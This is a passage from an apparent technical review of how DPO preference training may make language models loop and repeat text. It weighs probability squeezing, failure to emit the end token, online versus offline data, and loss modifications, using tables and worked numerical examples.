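| Constant weight instead of $w$ | 141.5 |
| No preference training | 140.7 |
| No modified SFT stage | 137.6 |
| No filtering of extremely unlikely rejected captions | 137.4 |

The abstract describes the cooling weight as the main source of the gains, but replacing it with a constant lowers the score by only 1.1 points. Training on extremely unlikely rejected captions lowers it by 5.2 points. The larger drop is consistent with the squeezing account, in which a negative update on an unlikely target raises the top token's probability mostly by lowering that of tokens other than the target. It also leaves the model below the 140.7 it scored with no preference training. Plain DPO also fell below that baseline, scoring 137.2.

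The modified SFT stage matters almost as much, but how it works is less clear. Zhang and colleagues say that it stops the model from suppressing rejected captions too early. As written, their formula adds a penalty when the negative log-probability of those captions falls below a threshold, meaning the captions are too likely. The penalty therefore lowers their probability, which contradicts the explanation, though the higher entropy and better captions may still be real.

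## From concentrated probability to repeated text

The measurements so far show how confident a model is about its next token. Looping is a property of generated text, so inferring it from that confidence takes further assumptions. For this step, Ren and Sutherland cite the GPT-2 study by Holtzman and colleagues as a source for a "repeater" phenomenon after preference tuning. But the word "repeater" doesn't occur in that study, which predates DPO and is about decoding from a pretrained model.

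### Loops in a pretrained model

Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the first 1 to 40 tokens of web documents held out from its training data and had it continue each one for up to 200 tokens. They collected 5,000 continuations per decoding method and counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that appeared three or more times in a row.

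| Source of the text | Repetitive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.28% | 12.38 |
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search with 16 candidates | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Sampling, $T = 1$ | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Sampling, $T = 0.9$ | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, $T = 1$ | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Sampling from the top 40 tokens, $T = 0.7$ | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |

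Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that GPT-2 assigned to a text's tokens. This mean was about 0.67 for text produced by greedy decoding and 0.08 for text written by people.

The two top-40 rows are the most relevant to DPO because they differ only in temperature. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 made repetition 11 times as common. Holtzman and colleagues report that temperatures below 0.9 severely increase repetition in plain sampling.

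GPT-2's beam search output was already much more probable under the model than human writing, so a more thorough search for higher-probability text wouldn't help. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people avoid stating the obvious, so good writing doesn't use the most predictable wording.

They also measured how the probability of a phrase changes as it repeats in the preceding text. For the vast majority of phrases they tried, the probability rose with each repetition, regardless of the phrase's length or whether it came from human text or consisted of random tokens.

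GPT-2 showed this feedback regardless of the decoding method, yet text sampled at $T = 1$ contained loops no more often than human writing does. A model can therefore have a strong tendency to continue loops but rarely enter one.

### The proposed link to DPO

Ren and Sutherland say only that concentration "could be a reasonable explanation" of degeneration. Their argument has three steps:

1. DPO raises the probability of the most likely token at many positions.
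2. Sampling at an unchanged temperature then picks that token more often, as it would at a lower temperature.
3. Some of these tokens repeat a phrase already in the text, and each repetition makes the next one more likely.

Small increases in token probabilities can make repetition much more likely. Suppose a model has just written a phrase of 20 tokens. If it gives each token of a second copy a probability of 0.80, it will repeat the whole phrase about 1% of the time ($0.80^{20} = 0.012$). At 0.95 per token, it will do so about 36% of the time.

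If the per-token probability stayed at 0.95, the model would write three more copies in a row about 5% of the time. If feedback instead raised it to 0.98 for the second copy and 0.99 for the third, the chance of all three would be about 20%. These numbers are invented, but they show how concentration and feedback could reinforce each other, with concentration making a loop easier to enter and feedback making it harder to leave.

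The evidence for the first step comes mostly from the argmax probe on preferred responses. Ren also tried prefixes made of random words and found that the top tokens gained probability there too, so the concentration isn't limited to contexts that resemble the training responses. During generation, however, the model conditions on its own earlier output, which doesn't resemble random words and may not resemble the preferred response either.

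The second step treats squeezing as though it were a lower temperature, which is only roughly right. Lowering the temperature multiplies the gap between any two logits by the same factor. A negative update of size $\eta$ instead widens the gap between two untargeted tokens by $\eta(p_i - p_j)$, which is almost nothing if both are unlikely. To see the difference, take the five-label distribution after three pushes on E, and compare it with the original distribution at the temperature that gives A the same probability:

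| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| After three pushes on E | 0.950 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
| Original at $T = 0.417$ | 0.950 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.00004 |

In both cases, sampling picks a token other than A 5% of the time. After squeezing, about a quarter of those picks are C or D, compared with about a twentieth at the low temperature. Tokens that are more unusual might break a loop more often, so GPT-2's repetition rates at low temperatures are a rough guide to how much repetition squeezing would cause, and could overstate it.

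Squeezing moves probability towards whichever token is most likely in the given context. For the third step, Ren describes these as "high-frequency tokens" that then trap the model, but the most likely token need not be a common word. After "The capital of", it might be the name of a country. Whether a chain of such tokens returns to its starting point depends on what the model learned before DPO.

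### How a repetition sustains itself

*What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) sorts explanations of looping into two families. One attributes repetitive output to repetitive training text. In an early version of this explanation, looping comes from "high-inflow" words, which many other words tend to lead to, so a chain of likely words keeps returning to them. A later study trained GPT-2 on data sorted by how repetitive it was and found that more repetitive data went with more repetitive output.

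In the other family of explanations, repetition comes from circuits in the trained network that copy earlier text. The best-known are induction heads, which match the current token to an earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that followed it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) describes evidence that neurons in the middle layers detect repeated patterns and neurons in higher layers amplify the copying.

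These two families of explanations overlap, because the amount of repetition in the training text also affects whether induction heads form. Neither requires preference training, so if they are right, DPO would at most trigger or strengthen a tendency to repeat that the model already had.

*Circular Reasoning* (2026) studied attention in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. When predicting a token, these models attend mainly to the very start of the text and to the most recent tokens. Once repeated text fills the recent tokens, attention to it rises abnormally. *Circular Reasoning* argues that this makes the model more confident in repeating the same tokens, although the repetition could also be partly causing the attention pattern.

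The most direct test of the feedback comes from speech models. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) studied models that can listen and talk at the same time. The experimenters inserted the word "purple", which had not come up in the conversation, and counted how often the model repeated it over the next 20 seconds. Inserting the word more times made both tested models repeat it more. Since the experimenters chose the word, the model's existing preference for it can't explain the increase.

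They also tracked the words that dominated naturally occurring loops in one of the models, PersonaPlex. These words became more frequent before the loops began. Most were short and common, such as "of", "you" and "yeah", so at least in this model, the trap consisted of high-frequency words.

#### Confidence before and during a loop

A model's confidence within a loop is weak evidence of squeezing. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) found that a model's predictions look fairly normal when a loop starts and become more confident as the text repeats. The paper reproduced this rise in confidence in a small model trained on artificial reasoning problems, whose training data included one endlessly looping trace per thousand examples.

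A calculation shows how so few examples could be enough. Suppose ordinary traces return to their starting point with probability 0.1 at each opportunity, while the rare looping traces always return. A model that had learned these frequencies would predict the first return with probability of about 0.10. After three returns, the odds that it is in a looping trace are about even, so it predicts a fourth with probability 0.55. After four returns, the predicted probability of another rises to 0.92, without any negative gradient.

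We should therefore expect a DPO model to be extremely confident in the middle of a loop, whether or not squeezing started the loop. The informative measurement is the model's confidence just before the first repetition.

Models may also repeat themselves because they are uncertain. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) reviews evidence that models fall back on repetition when they lack the knowledge to continue, and that smaller models do this more. The models Ren and Sutherland trained were small. If DPO damaged a model's knowledge, it could cause loops by making the model less sure of its next token, whereas their argument starts with the model becoming more sure.

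The prompt can also start a loop. *LoopGuard* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers found prompts that reliably drive models into sustained repetition. A comparison of models before and after DPO should therefore use the same prompts for both.

### Repetition after preference training

Ren and Sutherland show two looping outputs. One continues past its goodbye with repeated thanks to the user. The other starts with sensible advice about exercising one's calves, followed by a question about whether the user is sure, and then a long run of questions that begin "What if it makes you" and end differently.

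They write that both their standard pipeline and a modified one "inevitably generate such degenerate responses", but that the modified one did so less often. They give no count or rate for either, and don't say exactly how many degenerate replies they left out of their 1,000-question comparison. They also give no figure for the SFT model before DPO, so these outputs don't show that DPO made looping more common.

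In the thesis, Ren adds that repetitive or template-like output is a documented problem with other preference methods such as KTO and SimPO, especially when training is too aggressive or the data lacks diversity. Ren doesn't report how often this happens, either.

Two papers from 2026 do report figures from before and after DPO. *TD-DPO* (2026) trained dialogue models for therapy with autistic children to stop going along with a child's mistaken or evasive answers. It used 912 preference pairs for training, each made by changing a short reply as little as possible. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns give the 4-gram repetition rate, which measures how often sequences of four tokens recur, on the main benchmark and a second test set.

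| Model | Average length in tokens (benchmark) | Repetition (benchmark) | Repetition (second set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.84 | 0.82% | 0.31% |
| SFT | 9.54 | 0.98% | 0.58% |
| SFT, then DPO | 17.76 | 4.13% | 4.34% |
| SFT, then SimPO | 7.94 | 0.36% | 0.31% |
| SFT, then TD-DPO | 7.75 | 0.33% | 0.94% |

DPO made repetition about four times as common on one set and seven times as common on the other. The DPO model's replies were also longer, but length alone can't explain the increase, because the model before fine-tuning wrote even longer replies and repeated itself much less.

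The squeezing explanation does not easily account for SimPO, which also pushes down the probability of the rejected response but produced a model that repeated itself less than the SFT model did. A negative gradient is therefore not enough to cause loops, though differences in update size may have reduced repetition in the SimPO model.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) has a better control for the negative gradient. It trained a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal activations. After SFT on this task, it sampled eight reconstructions of each text and formed preference pairs from them with an automatic reward. It then trained one copy of the model on the pairs with DPO and another copy with SFT on the preferred responses alone:

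| Model | Within-output collapse | Score for the main idea | Score for details |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.008 | 0.254 | 0.335 |
| Further SFT on preferred responses | 0.006 | 0.257 | 0.344 |
| One round of DPO | 0.046 | 0.334 | 0.403 |

Within-output collapse, the rate of repetitive outputs, rose nearly sixfold under DPO but not under SFT on the same preferred responses. This is good evidence that the contrast with rejected responses caused the increase. The reconstructions also became more informative (last two columns), so repetition and task performance can increase together.

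Squeezing may not be the cause, however, because the size of the increase depended heavily on the reward. Seven versions of the reward gave collapse rates between 0.012 and 0.074, all above the SFT model's 0.008. Most of the rewards tested whether another model could answer questions from the reconstruction, and a text that states the right fact three times would still pass that test. DPO may have learned to repeat from pairs in which the preferred response was longer or more repetitive. Repetition also kept growing in later rounds, even though each round used new pairs sampled from the latest model. The rejected responses in those rounds were therefore not the unlikely outside text that the squeezing account emphasises.

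Neither paper measured whether predictions became more concentrated, so their results support the claim that DPO can make repetition more common, but not the claim that concentrated predictions cause it.

DPO can also make loops rarer when the rejected responses are loops, as *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) and *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) found.

### Peaked predictions and the end of a response

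A model can assign high probability to one token at every step without looping. If it gives a probability of 0.95 to each token in "Thank you." and then 0.95 to the token that ends the response, it will usually write the phrase once and stop. If it instead gives 0.95 to "Thank" after the full stop, it will usually write the phrase again, even though its predictions are just as peaked.

GPT-2, for example, often looped under beam search with 16 candidates, but Holtzman and colleagues found that it tended to stop immediately after the prompt with 64 or more. Moving probability towards the most likely output can therefore produce an empty output instead of repeated text.

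This suggests a rival explanation in which DPO makes the model worse at stopping. *TD-DPO* gives a similar diagnosis. On the reference replies, the DPO model assigned a substantially lower probability than the SFT model to the end-of-response token at the point where the reply should end. Another variant, OTPO, also assigned it a low probability there and repeated itself more than the SFT model, with repetition rates of 1.93% and 1.37% on the two sets.

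DPO could directly lower the probability of the end-of-response token. A complete rejected response normally ends with this token, so DPO pushes its probability down there unless the training code leaves it out of the loss. DPO also pushes the token's probability up at the end of the preferred response, but the two effects may differ in size.

Suppose that, after SFT on the preferred responses, the model gives the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.99 at the end of the preferred response and 0.80 at the end of the rejected one. The upward push raises the token's logit by $0.01\eta$ after the preferred response, while the downward push lowers it by $0.20\eta$ after the rejected one. If the two contexts are similar, as they would be for pairs that differ by a small edit, most of the downward push will carry over to the preferred response, and the token will become less likely after both.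 The next downward push is larger still, because the token's probability after the rejected response has fallen.

This isn't squeezing, because the end-of-response token is already the most likely one in both contexts. A small downward push on the most likely token spreads its probability over the alternatives, as the push on A did in the five-label example, and here all the alternatives continue the response. Squeezing from other examples should instead raise the probability of stopping wherever stopping was already the most likely option.

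*TD-DPO* gives less weight to tokens in the rejected response that also appear in the chosen one. This kept the end-of-response probability close to that of the SFT model and avoided most of the repetition, which fits the stopping explanation. But the method changes the weight of every shared token, so the result doesn't show that the end-of-response token alone caused the repetition.

The farewell in Ren and Sutherland's first example comes where a reply would normally end, so a failure to stop explains it at least as plausibly as squeezing does. The second example is harder to explain as a failure to stop, because its questions start in the middle of the advice. Their varied endings suggest that the model was locked into a template but not into particular words.

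Formatting tokens could cause a similar problem. Chat models use fixed markers to show where a turn begins and ends. If these markers count towards the loss, DPO pushes their probability up in the chosen response and down in the rejected one. These effects may not cancel, for the same reason as before. Because the markers appear in every training example, a small imbalance could add up over a run.

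The learning rate complicates all of these comparisons. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* used $1 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 20 times the rate in one set of Ren and Sutherland's experiments. A high rate would amplify squeezing, loss of the end-of-response token, and damage to the model's knowledge, so if the loops disappeared at a lower rate, that wouldn't show which mechanism caused them.

### An experiment to separate the causes

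One could train three copies of the same SFT model, the first with ordinary DPO, the second with more SFT on the preferred responses, and the third with DPO but with the end-of-response and formatting tokens left out of the loss. One could then run all three on the same test prompts.

*Demystifying OPD* (2026) studies models that learn from a teacher's scores on their own text, and two of its measures would suit this. The repetition rate is the share of responses whose final part compresses extremely well, as looping text does. The truncation rate is the share that reach the length limit without producing an end-of-response token. A model that rambles without looping would raise only the truncation rate.

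The explanations predict different results:

| Test | If concentration causes the loops | If failure to stop causes them |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the SFT model's temperature until its predictions are as concentrated as the DPO model's | It loops about as often as the DPO model | It loops less often than the DPO model |
| Raise the end-of-response logit in the DPO model to restore the SFT model's probability of stopping | Most loops that begin mid-reply remain | Most loops disappear |
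| Leave the end-of-response and formatting tokens out of the DPO loss | Most loops remain | Most loops disappear |

The first two tests change only the decoding, so anyone with the two trained models could run them with little compute. The temperature test should match the models on text they generated themselves, before any repetition begins, because the confidence that builds up within loops would distort the match.

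To check whether the learning rate contributes to repetition, one could repeat the DPO runs at several rates and compare checkpoints with the same reward margin. If higher rates still produced more loops, that would suggest large steps do some damage that the margin doesn't measure.

Whether uncertainty causes the repetition needs a separate test. For each loop, one could record the entropy of the DPO model's predictions over the 20 or so tokens before the first repeated phrase and compare it with the SFT model's entropy on the same text. The DPO model's entropy should be lower there if squeezing causes the loop, and higher if the model repeats itself because it doesn't know how to continue.

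Finally, one could insert the same phrase once, twice and three times into both models' context, as the speech experiment did with "purple", and measure the probability of another repetition. If DPO makes loops harder to leave, that probability should rise faster in the DPO model. If DPO only makes loops easier to enter, the probability should rise at about the same rate in both models, but the DPO model should start repeating itself unprompted more often.

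## How the source of the rejected responses changes the outcome

In the five-label example, a downward push on an unlikely token took probability mostly from tokens that nobody had rejected. How often a DPO run makes such pushes depends on where the rejected responses came from.

People and other models phrase things differently from the model in training, so a response from a fixed dataset usually contains tokens that this model would seldom choose. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, checked this with GPT-2 Large. They compared pairs of its responses with responses to the same prompts by PaLM 2 S, a newer Google model. GPT-2 Large gave clearly higher log-probabilities to its own responses, including the rejected ones, than to PaLM's. They don't say whether the responses were equally long, so length may account for part of the gap.

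With fixed pairs, the same rejected responses recur every epoch, and DPO lowers their probability further each time, even if they are already extremely unlikely.

### Why sampling reduces squeezing

Consider one context, and suppose that the rejected responses continue with token $i$ a fraction $\mu_i$ of the time. Each downward push changes that token's logit by $\eta\,(p_i - \mathbb{1}[i=y])$, so the average change is

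$$\overline{\Delta z_i} = \eta\,(p_i - \mu_i)$$

A token's logit rises if the model produces the token more often than it appears in the rejected responses. When those responses come from another source, the model's most likely token often meets this condition.

Now suppose the model wrote the rejected responses itself. If the judge's verdict did not depend on this token, $\mu_i$ would equal $p_i$ and the average change would be zero. More generally, let $r_i$ be the chance that the judge rejects a response that continues with token $i$, and let $R$ be the average of $r_i$ weighted by $p_i$. Then $\mu_i = p_i r_i / R$, and the average change is $\eta\,p_i\,(1 - r_i/R)$. A token gains only if the judge rejects responses that continue with it less often than average, which is what preference training is supposed to achieve.

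In the five-label example, A starts with a probability of 0.70. After a single downward push of size 1, A's probability averages 0.676 if the target is drawn from the model's own distribution, and 0.783 if all five labels are equally likely to be the target. These figures are calculated from the update rule, not measured in experiments. Sampling from the model also limits repeated pushes on the same label, because each push makes that label less likely to be drawn again. E is the target in one draw out of 100 at first, but in only about one out of 500 after one push on it.

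These are averages, though, and individual updates can still squeeze probability toward the most likely tokens. If every position in a response had one token with probability 0.01, a sampled response of 100 tokens would contain at least one such token 63% of the time. Pushing that token's probability down has the same effect whether the model or another source wrote it. A judge that penalises unusual wording would also systematically favour the most likely tokens. Samples also become off-policy if the trainer keeps using them after the model has changed.

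These failures can still occur when responses are sampled from the model. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates collapse with responses the model had sampled, and in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* repetition kept growing even though each round drew new pairs from the latest model.

### Online and offline training compared

In online training, the model writes new responses throughout the run and a judge labels them. Offline training uses a fixed set of labelled pairs. Guo and colleagues trained PaLM 2 XS with DPO both ways. The offline version learned from existing human preferences. The online version sampled two responses to each prompt at temperature 0.9 and had a larger model, PaLM 2 L, choose between them. Human raters then compared the best model from each method and scored the responses from 1 to 5:

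| Task | Online better | Tie | Offline better | Online score | Offline score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR) | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% | 3.95 | 3.46 |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% | 4.08 | 3.44 |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% | 4.41 | 3.57 |

On TL;DR, the offline model's win rate against the SFT model fell sharply after about 3,500 steps, while the online model's kept rising. This pattern is consistent with damage from long offline training. Guo and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, but a win rate can't show whether the cause was overfitting or squeezing.

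The comparison also changes the source of the labels, which came from a strong model for online DPO and from people for offline DPO. On TL;DR, with Gemini Pro as the judge, online DPO beat offline DPO 82% of the time with the large annotator, 47% with a small one and 36% with one the same size as the model in training. Human raters gave the version with the same-size annotator 3.41, about the same as offline DPO's 3.46. So on-policy responses with mediocre labels were no better than off-policy responses with human labels, at least on this task.

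*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) controlled for this better. The largest model, with 11 billion parameters, labelled every pair in four public datasets and served as the final judge. In offline training, a 770-million-parameter model learned directly from the labelled pairs, while in online training, a separate preference model learned from the same pairs and then judged the new samples. Both methods used IPO, a loss similar to DPO's that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one.

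At an equal KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally gave better responses than offline training, and its best results were better on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. The offline runs had the advantage of a search over learning rates, regularisation strengths and run lengths, while the online runs used one setting.

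They then saved all the responses and labels from an online run, shuffled them and used them as a fixed dataset. Keeping the original order would have reproduced the online run exactly, but training on the shuffled data did little better than training on the ordinary offline data, except on the chat dataset. Light shuffling did no harm, so the samples don't have to be perfectly fresh.

This is the best evidence here that the match between the responses and the *current* model matters, since the content and the labels were the same. By itself, it doesn't show that the negative gradient is responsible. But Tang and colleagues also trained on only the better response of each pair, with no downward push, and the shuffled data then worked about as well as online training. Order mattered much more when the loss pushed responses down, as the squeezing account would predict. This comparison covers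 only the range of KL divergence reached by the loss without the downward push.

However, squeezing can't fully explain the gap. Even without a downward push on the rejected responses, ordinary offline data led to worse results than online data on two of the three datasets tested this way.

### Ranking improves more than writing

In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the offline models' accuracy at ranking the dataset's pairs, measured by the sign of the reward margin, rose from chance to between 60% and 70%. The online models stayed slightly below 50% on the same pairs but wrote better responses. Among the offline models, accuracy was only weakly related to response quality.

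The online models' low accuracy is understandable, because they trained on constantly changing pairs of their own responses and not on ranking a fixed set of responses from other sources. A practitioner who compared the two runs by accuracy on held-out dataset pairs would choose the model that produces worse responses.

Accuracy on a model's own responses wouldn't have helped either, because none of the models, online or offline, ranked pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

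The log-probability of the preferred responses fell in every experiment, and fell most in the offline ones. Tang and colleagues conclude that offline training often fits the labels by making the preferred responses unlikely and the rejected ones even less likely. They note that such a model can still improve on the SFT model, as theirs did, but much less directly than when training raises the probability of good responses that the model already tends to write.

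Offline training barely improved on the SFT model when both responses in every pair came from the finished online model, even though that model was far better than the SFT model. Datasets in which at least one response came from the SFT model worked better. At the start of training, an excellent response that the model would almost never write seems less useful than an ordinary one that it might write.

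The experiments used models from the T5 family, already dated in 2024, with 770 million to 11 billion parameters. The gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly as model size increased.

### When a fixed dataset is good enough

*Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the value of on-policy sampling and a negative gradient depends on how likely the reference model is to produce the best responses. If it already gives them high probability, offline supervised training can work well, and neither technique may be necessary. If it finds them unlikely, sampling generally helps. A negative gradient helps too, particularly when the preference data is far from what the reference model would write. The evidence comes from small artificial problems and from language models trained with two public datasets,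 AlpacaFarm and UltraFeedback.

The chat dataset of Tang and colleagues may be an easy case. Plain offline SFT on its preferred responses did as well as online training, or slightly better when the model moved far from its starting point.

Tajwar and colleagues also found that methods with a negative gradient tend to beat purely supervised ones, even offline. This is in tension with the view that pushing down unlikely responses is the main danger. Their explanation is that supervised objectives spread probability over all the good responses in the data, whereas objectives with a negative gradient can quickly move it onto a few of them. If so, concentration is part of why these methods work. It does harm when the probability gathers on something other than a good response, and in offline training the judge has not evaluated most of what the model is likely to write.

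*Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) replaces the online preference labels with numerical scores from an AI judge and uses them to weight SFT on the sampled responses. It reports better results than the online method of Guo and colleagues. Weighted SFT normally raises the probability of some responses more than others without pushing any down, so at least some of the benefit of online data doesn't depend on which responses are pushed down. The paper wasn't designed to compare online with offline data, though, and the improvement may come from the scores, which carry more information than preference labels.

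### Separating the two pushes during a run

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, object that Ren and Sutherland analyse a single negative update, whereas in DPO the upward and downward pushes interact over thousands of steps. To separate them, they let a DPO run finish and had the final model answer held-out prompts by greedy decoding. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and calculated whether each half of the update was moving the model towards those answers. The score is a dot product:

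$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the SFT loss on the final model's answers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$ is the upward or downward half of the DPO loss. A positive score means a small step on that half would make the final answers more likely.

Training a model only to push responses down gave positive scores throughout, so negative updates alone did steer the model towards particular outputs. The results were different for ordinary DPO, which also pushes responses up. When Pythia-2.8B was trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new prompts from the same dataset, most of the effect came from the upward push, and the downward push had no clear effect. On prompts from Anthropic-HH, the downward push moved the model away from its final answers early in training and towards them later. Qwen3-1.7B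 showed a similar late change.

This counts against any claim that squeezing drives an offline DPO run from start to finish. If the downward pushes on rejected responses had steadily made the model's final outputs more likely, the score should have been positive for both kinds of prompt. But Wang and colleagues chose their training settings for stability, so the runs may never have reached the point where outputs degenerate. It would be useful to repeat the calculation on a run whose outputs end up as repetitive loops, using those loops as the final answers.

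They also examined PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that train on the model's own samples. In both, the downward half of the update offset the upward half and didn't steer the model towards any stable target. The average-update formula suggests that this happens because most of the downward pushes on sampled text land on tokens that are already likely, which tends to make the model's distribution less concentrated.

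### SFT on both responses before DPO

Ren and Sutherland tried bringing the model closer to the data, instead of using sampling to bring the data closer to the model. Their pipeline, "extend", runs SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses, then ordinary DPO on the same pairs. The SFT makes the rejected responses likely enough for DPO to push them down without taking as much probability from other responses.

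The five-label example shows how this works. Suppose that SFT raises the rejected token, E, from 0.01 to 0.60 and shrinks the others in proportion. The table follows both versions through pushes of size 1 on E:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary start | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.050 | 0.040 | 0.01 |
| After one push | 0.805 | 0.139 | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.002 |
| After three pushes | 0.950 | 0.038 | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.00006 |
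| Extended start | 0.283 | 0.081 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.60 |
| After one push | 0.416 | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.018 | 0.446 |
| After three pushes | 0.804 | 0.082 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.084 |

With the extended SFT data, the first push down on E raises the probabilities of A, B, C and D. By the third push, E is unlikely and B, C and D are falling. A is then about as likely as it was after one push in the ordinary version. In this example, extending the SFT data delays the squeezing but doesn't prevent it.

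Ren and Sutherland tested the pipeline on Qwen1.5-1.8B with 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH. The preferred responses followed almost the same curve during SFT as in the standard pipeline, and the rejected ones became much more likely. During DPO, the other tracked responses lost probability more slowly. The argmax sequence's log-probability was higher than in the standard pipeline at the end of SFT, dropped when DPO began, and finished well below it. With UltraFeedback, it rose slowly at first instead of dropping.

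They then compared the replies of the two models to 1,000 test questions. These are the shares of comparisons that the extended model won:

| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 Turbo as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.54 |

The extended model was slightly worse before DPO, as expected of a model trained on the worse answers, but better afterward. Both judges preferred its replies after four epochs to those after two or six, so longer training eventually reduced quality in this pipeline too.

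The size of the measured benefit depends on the judge. With about 1,000 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of roughly 0.016, so Claude's 0.52 after two epochs is compatible with no difference, but GPT-3.5's 0.65 is not. This standard error covers only the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs. Guo and colleagues found that Gemini Pro's judgments matched human preferences about 70% of the time, and they warn that both human and model judges often favour longer responses.

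The win rates also cover only the replies that didn't break down, so they are no evidence about repetition.

The extended model was also trained on twice as many responses per SFT epoch, so some of its advantage may come from extra training or more varied text. A control could replace the added rejected responses with rewordings of the preferred ones. If the advantage comes from reduced squeezing, this control should help less, because it would leave the rejected responses unlikely.

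The experiments of Tang and colleagues suggest that SFT on both responses can't replace sampling. Their SFT stage used both responses from every pair, but offline training still did worse than online training and lowered the probability of the preferred responses. They used a different loss and different models, so their results don't contradict the win rates.

#### When the rejected responses are harmful

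Ren and Sutherland defend running SFT on both responses before DPO, arguing that both are often reasonable. If the rejected response explains how to hurt someone, SFT trains the model to do the same. They expect DPO to undo this because its gradient is large while the margin between the two responses is small. That argument covers the rejected responses in the dataset, but SFT also raises the probability of similar text, and DPO may not lower all of it again.

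The reward margin would be a poor guide to how far the final model separates the preferred and rejected responses, because it measures change from the SFT model. Suppose the standard SFT model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −90 and the rejected one −120, while the extended SFT model gives both −90. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a reward margin of 4 means that DPO has widened the gap by 40. The standard model then separates the two responses by 70 and the extended model by only 40, even though the reward margin is the same. For safety data, it would be safer to extend SFT only with rejected responses that would be acceptable to show a user, and to test the final model directly on harmful requests.

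### Looping outputs as rejected responses

The most direct way to reduce repetition with a model's own text is to collect its loops and mark them as rejected. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024) and *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) both found that DPO with these rejected responses makes loops rarer. This is consistent with the squeezing account, because the next repeated token inside a loop is usually the most likely one, and a small decrease in its probability flattens the distribution.

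The pushes probably reduce repetition mostly near the start of the loop. A push lowers its target's logit by $\eta(1-p_y)$, so a token with probability 0.80 gets a push 20 times as strong as a token with probability 0.99. Deep inside the loop, the model is so confident that the update barely changes its predictions. But a modest change near the start can make a full repeat much less likely. For a 20-token phrase, lowering the probability of each repeated token from 0.80 to 0.70 cuts the chance of a complete second copy from 1.2% to 0.08%.

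The success of this method is weak evidence about why the loops arose. Training against repeated text should make it less likely, whether the repetition came from squeezing, from copying circuits or from a model that had no further content to generate. The method would also help a model that fails to stop, because a loop that runs into the length limit contains no end-of-response token, while the preferred response normally ends with one. DPO would then raise the probability of that token in the preferred response, with no matching push down in the rejected one.

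Loops written by another model would make a more informative test. Holtzman and colleagues found that repeating a phrase makes GPT-2 more likely to repeat it again, even when the phrase is random. So although these loops are off-policy, after a copy or two the model may assign them as much probability as its own. Only the first copy would still contain many of the unlikely tokens expected to cause squeezing. If squeezing causes repetition, leaving that copy out of the loss should make these loops work better as rejected responses.

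## Changes to the loss and what to measure during training

A trainer with only a fixed dataset can still change the loss, the optimiser step or the stopping point. Studies of these remedies report almost entirely log-probabilities, win rates and benchmark scores, which are only indirect evidence about repetition.

### Supporting the preferred response

The simplest change adds the SFT loss on the preferred response, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL):

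$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO+NLL}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, point out that the balance between the two terms shifts during training. The downward push has weight $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$, which shrinks as the reward margin $m$ grows. The upward push has the same weight plus a constant $\alpha$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 1, the upward push is 21 times as strong as the downward one at the start and more than 500 times as strong at a reward margin of 4, where the method is close to plain SFT.

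To make the dynamics easy to see, Cho and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 epochs on 1% of UltraFeedback. Plain DPO made both the preferred and rejected responses less likely. With the added term, the preferred response's probability rose towards 100%, the rejected one's fell towards 0%, and the model moved far from the reference model.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Writing $r^+$ and $r^-$ for $\beta$ times each response's log-ratio to the reference model, the loss is

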